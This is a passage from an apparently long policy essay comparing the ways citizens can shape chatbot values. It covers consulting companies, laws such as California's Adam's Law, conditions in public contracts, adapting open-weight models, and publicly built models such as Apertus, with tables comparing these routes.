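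None of these companies is known to have asked for a change in a model's values, but a sponsor could quietly pressure builders just as a ministry that controls the next grant could. The risk is greatest for a project like Latam-GPT, where one company's gift makes up a large share of the total. Builders could reduce this risk by publishing the terms of each agreement and keeping sponsors out of decisions about the charter and example answers.

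Large public budgets don't prevent dependence on foreign companies either. Canada is investing 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years in computing for AI. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) asks whether the money will benefit Canadians or just go to American technology companies, and notes that OpenAI's lobbyist has met officials in Ottawa. If the money pays for computing capacity that a foreign company controls, that company may keep the hardware and expertise when the contract ends.

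### A charter after the money runs out

No publicly built model trained on a charter appears to have lost its funding yet, so the effects of such a loss are partly guesswork. If the Swiss AI Initiative closed, existing copies of Apertus would keep answering as they do now. The charter would still influence the 8B model through its training, and both models through the recommended system prompt. Users might not notice any difference for months.

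The model would gradually become out of date as Switzerland changed. If Swiss voters repealed the ban on face coverings, Apertus might still describe it as current law. Operators could correct some facts through search tools or new instructions, but each would do so differently. The charter's promise of revision through public participation would remain on the website, but nobody would be left to make the revisions.

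Full openness makes the project easier to rescue. Another university could take the published code, data and judge's instructions, revise a clause of the charter, and repeat the training for the 8B model for about $640 in computing costs. The AI judge would still be available, since Alibaba has released its weights.

Deciding who has the right to revise the charter would be harder. A university, a telecoms company and a campaign group could each publish a new version of Apertus and claim it reflects what Swiss people want. Without a recognised successor, most users would get whichever version their employer or chatbot provider installed.

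A funder could prepare for this by naming a successor in the original grant, such as a national library or a parliamentary office, and setting aside money for two or three revisions. Most of this money would pay for engineers, independent testing and the time of the citizens who choose between the versions, with little spent on computing.

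## Other ways citizens can shape model values

Citizens can advise companies, elect politicians who regulate chatbots, or adapt an open-weight model. Public bodies can attach conditions to what they buy, and a government could pay engineers, testers and citizens to work on models built by others. Building a public model is worth the cost only if it adds something to these options, most of which are cheaper.

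### Advising a company

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, and explained their rankings. They did not have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's long document on how it wants its models to behave.

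OpenAI asked people to judge particular answers rather than principles that almost anyone would accept, which avoids a weakness of the Swiss charter survey. But OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants could not raise other subjects.

A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that the model had already trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

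Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the exercise, lists three of the results:

| Subject | Participants' view | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion aimed at a general audience | The existing rule left room for interpretation | Adopted: the permission explicitly covers any politician, party or campaign |
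| Political persuasion tailored to individuals or groups | Many wanted more of it | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share wanted it | Deferred until OpenAI has worked out safeguards |

The new wording on political persuasion is in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. It allows ChatGPT to write a speech in favour of a veil ban, whichever party that helps, but not a letter that plays on young mothers' fears to win their votes. The earlier wording already allowed general persuasion, so the change mostly clarified the rule.

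The two requests that OpenAI turned down or postponed both concerned rules that users and developers cannot override, which the company says it was less likely to change. Disagreements are the best evidence of influence, and OpenAI kept its position in both of these. It reasonably argued, about political targeting, that people who judge one answer at a time can't see what would happen if millions of users asked for the same thing. However, it never showed the participants its final proposals, so nobody checked whether the participants agreed with them. The exercise ranks as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

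OpenAI's staff still decide what goes into the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. The company says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024. It also makes public commitments, such as never deliberately using hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Users can publicly criticize OpenAI if it breaks this promise, but the company is free to delete it.

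Published rules make it easier to criticise a company, because outsiders can compare its models' answers with the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) does this for several companies. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec, partly because training lags behind changes to the document.

Even a perfectly trained model would sometimes have to interpret its principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model to a judge who must rely on values when rules and earlier cases support more than one answer. If citizens persuaded a company to adopt a new principle, the company's training would still determine how the model applied it in hard cases.

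### Passing a law

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which directly regulates some of a chatbot's values. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him.

The law defines the "companion chatbots" it covers by what they can do. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to apply to some general-purpose chatbots too, since these can remember a user and meet social needs. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, turn off long-term memory by default and submit to independent audits.

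Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that companies will also be liable if they don't take reasonable measures against certain kinds of answer, including romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that isolates users from friends and family. A rule against excessive flattery requires a model to give less weight to pleasing the user, which is a choice about its values.

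Voters elected the legislators who passed the law, but companies had a large part in writing it. An OpenAI vice-president worked with the bill's authors, and OpenAI says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Anthropic is exempt from most of the law's duties because it does not admit users under 18, although Eichen and Leong point out that such companies must still check ages and publish how they do so. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape similar rules in other states to exempt some of their main products.

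Business groups had preferred this process to a popular vote. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing an earlier draft of the bill, praises the legislature as the place where all stakeholders can have a seat and contrasts it with recent proposals for a ballot initiative. A ballot initiative would have given ordinary Californians the final decision, though companies could have spent heavily on the campaign.

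Most of the new duties begin in July 2027, so nobody yet knows how much they will change chatbots' answers. A British case shows that legal pressure can work quickly. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes a worldwide backlash after people used the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, announced an investigation on 12 January 2026, and X announced restrictions two days later.

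Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) calls this a rare win for regulators. The win was incomplete, since the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the next morning users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear.

Law can set limits that most citizens accept, and few people defend manipulating children or undressing strangers. But a democracy has good reasons not to use law to settle how chatbots handle political disagreements such as the veil question. If a parliament prescribed how every private chatbot must discuss a veil ban, the governing majority would control what its opponents read, as under China's content rules.

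### Writing conditions into public contracts

A public buyer can set requirements for the models it buys without regulating everyone else's. A city that wants a chatbot for residents could require it to state the current law on veils and then give the main arguments on both sides. Before signing, officials could ask the model about veils in several hundred different ways and reject it if it usually favoured one side. They would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model, and the contract would need to let them leave if the new version failed.

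The American order on ideologically neutral AI is the clearest current example of such conditions. Suppliers can comply partly through disclosure, so an agency may receive all the required documents even if the model's answers don't change. A stricter contract would require a minimum score on a published test.

The condition may also affect only the version that the government buys. A supplier could use a special system prompt to give officials a neutral assistant and leave its public chatbot unchanged. This would be enough for a migration office that wants reliable summaries of asylum files, but not for citizens who want to change the answers the public chatbot gives.

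A single town has little bargaining power and can't expect a trillion-dollar company to retrain a model, but the 27 Dutch councils already testing GPT-NL in the same chatbot could write one set of conditions together. They would also have to tell residents they were doing so, because hardly anyone reads software tenders. If officials write the conditions alone, citizens' influence again depends on what those officials think people want.

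### Adapting an open-weight model

AI Singapore has both built its own models and adapted existing ones. Its earliest SEA-LION models were small and trained from scratch on permissively licensed text. According to Schneier on Security, more recent versions are mostly commercial models from Google and Alibaba with additional training, which reflects how hard it is to balance cost with usefulness. AI Singapore gained stronger models but could no longer inspect or choose the original training data. Its newer version based on Apertus recovers some of that transparency without the cost of pretraining.

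Adapting an existing model takes little computing power and gives a public body control over post-training, where developers make most of their deliberate choices about values. A system prompt takes even less computing power but is less reliable, as Luther and Brown found when they told models to answer like French people.

Adaptation works best for a specific purpose. Peter and Devlin give one example of a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote. Before a referendum on face coverings, a canton could adapt an open model for this task, using examples approved by campaigners on both sides, without changing its other models. The campaigners could agree on how the chatbot should explain one ballot paper even if they never agree on how a general chatbot should behave.

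Paying residents to write or rate the examples wouldn't necessarily give them influence over the model's values. Peter and Devlin cite research in which paid annotators tended to follow what they thought their employer wanted instead of their own views. A resident paid by the canton might write what sounds official. The canton could reduce this effect by letting residents write their own instructions or having an independent group run the work.

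### How the routes compare

The ratings below are rough judgments of current practice in the cases above. They would change if, for example, a company made public votes binding.

| Route | Accountability | Voice | Transmission | Reach | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a company | Weak: staff approve the rules and citizens can't replace them | Weak: the company chooses which requests to accept | Medium: the company trains on its own rules, but models lag behind them | Strong: ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users | Weak: the company can stop asking |
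| Law | Strong: voters can remove legislators | Medium: citizens can campaign, but companies help write the text | Medium: audits and liability create pressure, but most of California's duties haven't begun | Strong: the rules cover many popular services | Strong: a law lasts until legislators repeal it |
| Procurement | Medium: officials answer to elected politicians | Weak: few citizens know about the contracts | Medium: buyers can test answers, but may accept disclosure instead | Medium: public services have many users, but private use may not change | Medium: each renewal allows changes, but a new government can drop the conditions |
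| Adaptation | Medium: a council answers to voters, but a private adapter need not | Medium: residents can help write examples if the adapter lets them | Medium: training changes answers, but some inherited values remain | Medium: a strong model can serve many public offices, but only where the adapter installs it | Medium: retraining is cheap, but new base models may stop coming |
| Public building | Medium: parliament controls the money, but researchers control the values | Weak: surveys and assemblies have not bound the builders | Medium: the builder controls training, but the effect of Apertus's charter is unproven | Weak: most people use stronger commercial models | Weak: many grants are short and pretraining is expensive |

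Public building rates the same as the other routes on transmission, and at least one of them rates higher in every other column. Any advantages it has are therefore mostly indirect, or depend on builders giving citizens more power than they do now.

### The case for a public option

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier made the best-known argument for these advantages in June 2026, in response to a proposal by US senator Bernie Sanders. The senator wanted the government to take half the shares of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would let it block harmful decisions through its votes and board seats.

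Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, reply that a government that owns shares wants them to rise in value, so it might weaken regulation or encourage careless use of AI to protect its investment. They cite Norway, whose public fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this ownership hasn't made the companies greener and has held back the government's own climate policy.

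Sanders and Schneier propose an "AI public option", analogous to a public health insurance plan that competes with private ones. Public institutions under democratic control would build and run models, and private companies would have to do at least as well to win business. They distinguish this from "sovereign AI", a term that they say companies often use for marketing and that doesn't guarantee public control.

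A public model gives citizens a standard for judging companies. When a supplier says that it can't reveal its training data or respect website owners' opt-outs, a ministry can reply that the public model Apertus does both. This works only where the public model is better. A ministry can use Apertus to press a company on transparency, but not on mathematics, and nobody has published results showing that Apertus gives more balanced answers about veils.

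Building models also keeps expertise in public institutions. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 others contributed. People who have trained a large model can tell a parliament whether a company's objection to a proposed rule has a technical basis or just suits the company. Adapting and testing models would teach many of the same skills, but not how to assemble a corpus or run months of pretraining. Keeping these people is difficult. Schlag told Schneier on Security that much of the work of maintaining a civic model doesn't help an academic career.

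Finally, a public model is a fallback. In June 2026, the American government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which showed that a country can lose a service it relies on without having done anything wrong. An office that can switch to Apertus would keep working, though less well. Being able to switch also lets it bargain harder with its supplier. Downloaded copies of Llama or Qwen offer similar protection for a few years, until they become outdated.

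Another part of the argument concerns values more directly. An extract in Vumetric's *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024) suggests that a public agency would give the public a say in questions such as whether to train on copyrighted works and who gets access when computing power is scarce. Laws about a chatbot's answers don't usually cover these decisions, and adapters can't reverse them because someone else has already made them.

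Apertus is the best existing example of a publicly built model, but for now it is not under the democratic control that Sanders and Schneier call for. Schneier on Security reports that the Apertus scientists don't want to take on obligations to politicians or give up authority over their project, and that its independence from political institutions is deliberate. A new cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, is to work with the Swiss AI Initiative and could in principle give users a vote.

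### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Opponents of publicly built models can accept all these benefits and still object to the cost. OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million would pay 37 specialists €200,000 a year each for five years. They could affect models that people already use by auditing popular chatbots, writing contract conditions for hundreds of councils, and adapting a new open model whenever a better one appeared.

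Applying the earlier five-condition calculation to a law shows how much reach matters. In that example, which used invented numbers, a change in public opinion was expected to affect 1.5% of conversations through a public model with a 5% share. Suppose the same change has a 10% chance of producing a law, the law has an 80% chance of changing chatbots' answers, and it covers 90% of conversations. The expected effect is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 7.2% of conversations. The public model would need a 24% share to match this, even though its builders are five times as likely as the legislature to respond.

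The comparison favours law for flattery and the protection of children, but it favours the public model for the veil question. Legislators should probably not prescribe answers to that question, so the chance of a suitable law is close to zero.

Opponents of publicly built models can argue that councils could buy or adapt a more capable model instead, which is a stronger argument than pointing to law. Most of a public model's dependable users are in public services, and a council can reach the same people with the other model. It could give that model the same instructions about topics such as veils, and residents would also get better answers about rubbish collection. On this view, citizens can control the part that matters to them without owning the whole process.

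The strongest objection to building a model for the sake of its values is that governments could adapt existing open models instead. It is the strongest because it doesn't rely on people preferring ChatGPT. The objection is weaker in two situations. Speakers of a neglected language may find no open model good enough to adapt, as Apertus's large lead in Romansh suggests. And if every government adapted other people's models, there would be no public base model to use when companies stopped releasing theirs. Several countries could share the cost of one fully open base model, so this second problem justifies some public building but not a separate model in every country.

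Cancelling a model would free money and computing time, but would not by itself produce a law, which needs a majority in parliament. The most direct trade-off is between building a model and adapting an existing one, since both need the same engineers.

### Whether public models have changed companies

By putting pressure on companies, public models could benefit people who never use them. There appears to be no documented case of a public model making a company change its own model's values. Sanders and Schneier call Apertus only "suggestive" of how public institutions could apply such pressure, and name no company that has responded.

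Data practices are a likely place for the pressure to appear first, because Apertus is unusually strict about them. According to Schneier on Security in February 2026, five months after Apertus's release, no other developer was known to have matched its filtering of websites that opt out. This is weak evidence that the pressure has failed, because five months is a short time to change how a company collects data, and companies don't always announce such changes.

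Proton is a partial exception, since it changed what it sells by adding a public model, Apertus, to its Lumo assistant. But Proton already promoted privacy and independence from large American tech companies, so Apertus suited its existing strategy. It would be better evidence if a company lost a contract to a public model because of how its own model answered contested questions, and then retrained that model.
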